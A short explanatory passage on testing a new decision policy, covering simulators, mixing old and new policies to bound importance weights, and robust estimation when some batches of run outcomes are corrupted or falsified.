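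Fresh runs can expose people to an untested policy. Using a simulator avoids this and takes only computing time, but the result then depends on the simulator's accuracy. With patients, even the 67 runs needed for a typical log to pass may be too many, and reaching 90% power could take about 150.

Mixing the two policies exposes more people to the new one than a direct test does. Suppose the tester uses the new policy in a randomly chosen third of the trajectories and the old one in the rest, then computes every weight relative to this mixture. No weight can exceed 3, so a typical log passes with 600 records. But 200 of those records are runs of the new policy, three times as many as in a direct test. Mixing does spread the risk over a longer period, which gives doctors more time to notice harm and stop.

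Someone can also falsify fresh runs, so the tester still needs an allowance. For pass/fail outcomes, it helps to group the runs by where they came from. Cho and colleagues study records that each contain the number of failures in a batch of m runs. If random corruption affects a share ε of the batches and the failure rate is p, the best estimator's error from corruption is of order

ε × √( p(1 − p)/m ) + ε/m.

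With a 5% failure rate and 1% corruption, this is about 0.012 for single runs and 0.0003 for batches of 100. Uncorrupted batches have similar failure counts, so a false count can do much damage only if it is far enough from the others to stand out. The gain from batching depends on corruption affecting whole batches, such as all the runs from one faulty test site. An attacker who can change one outcome in every batch could hide failures at every site without making any of them look unusual.
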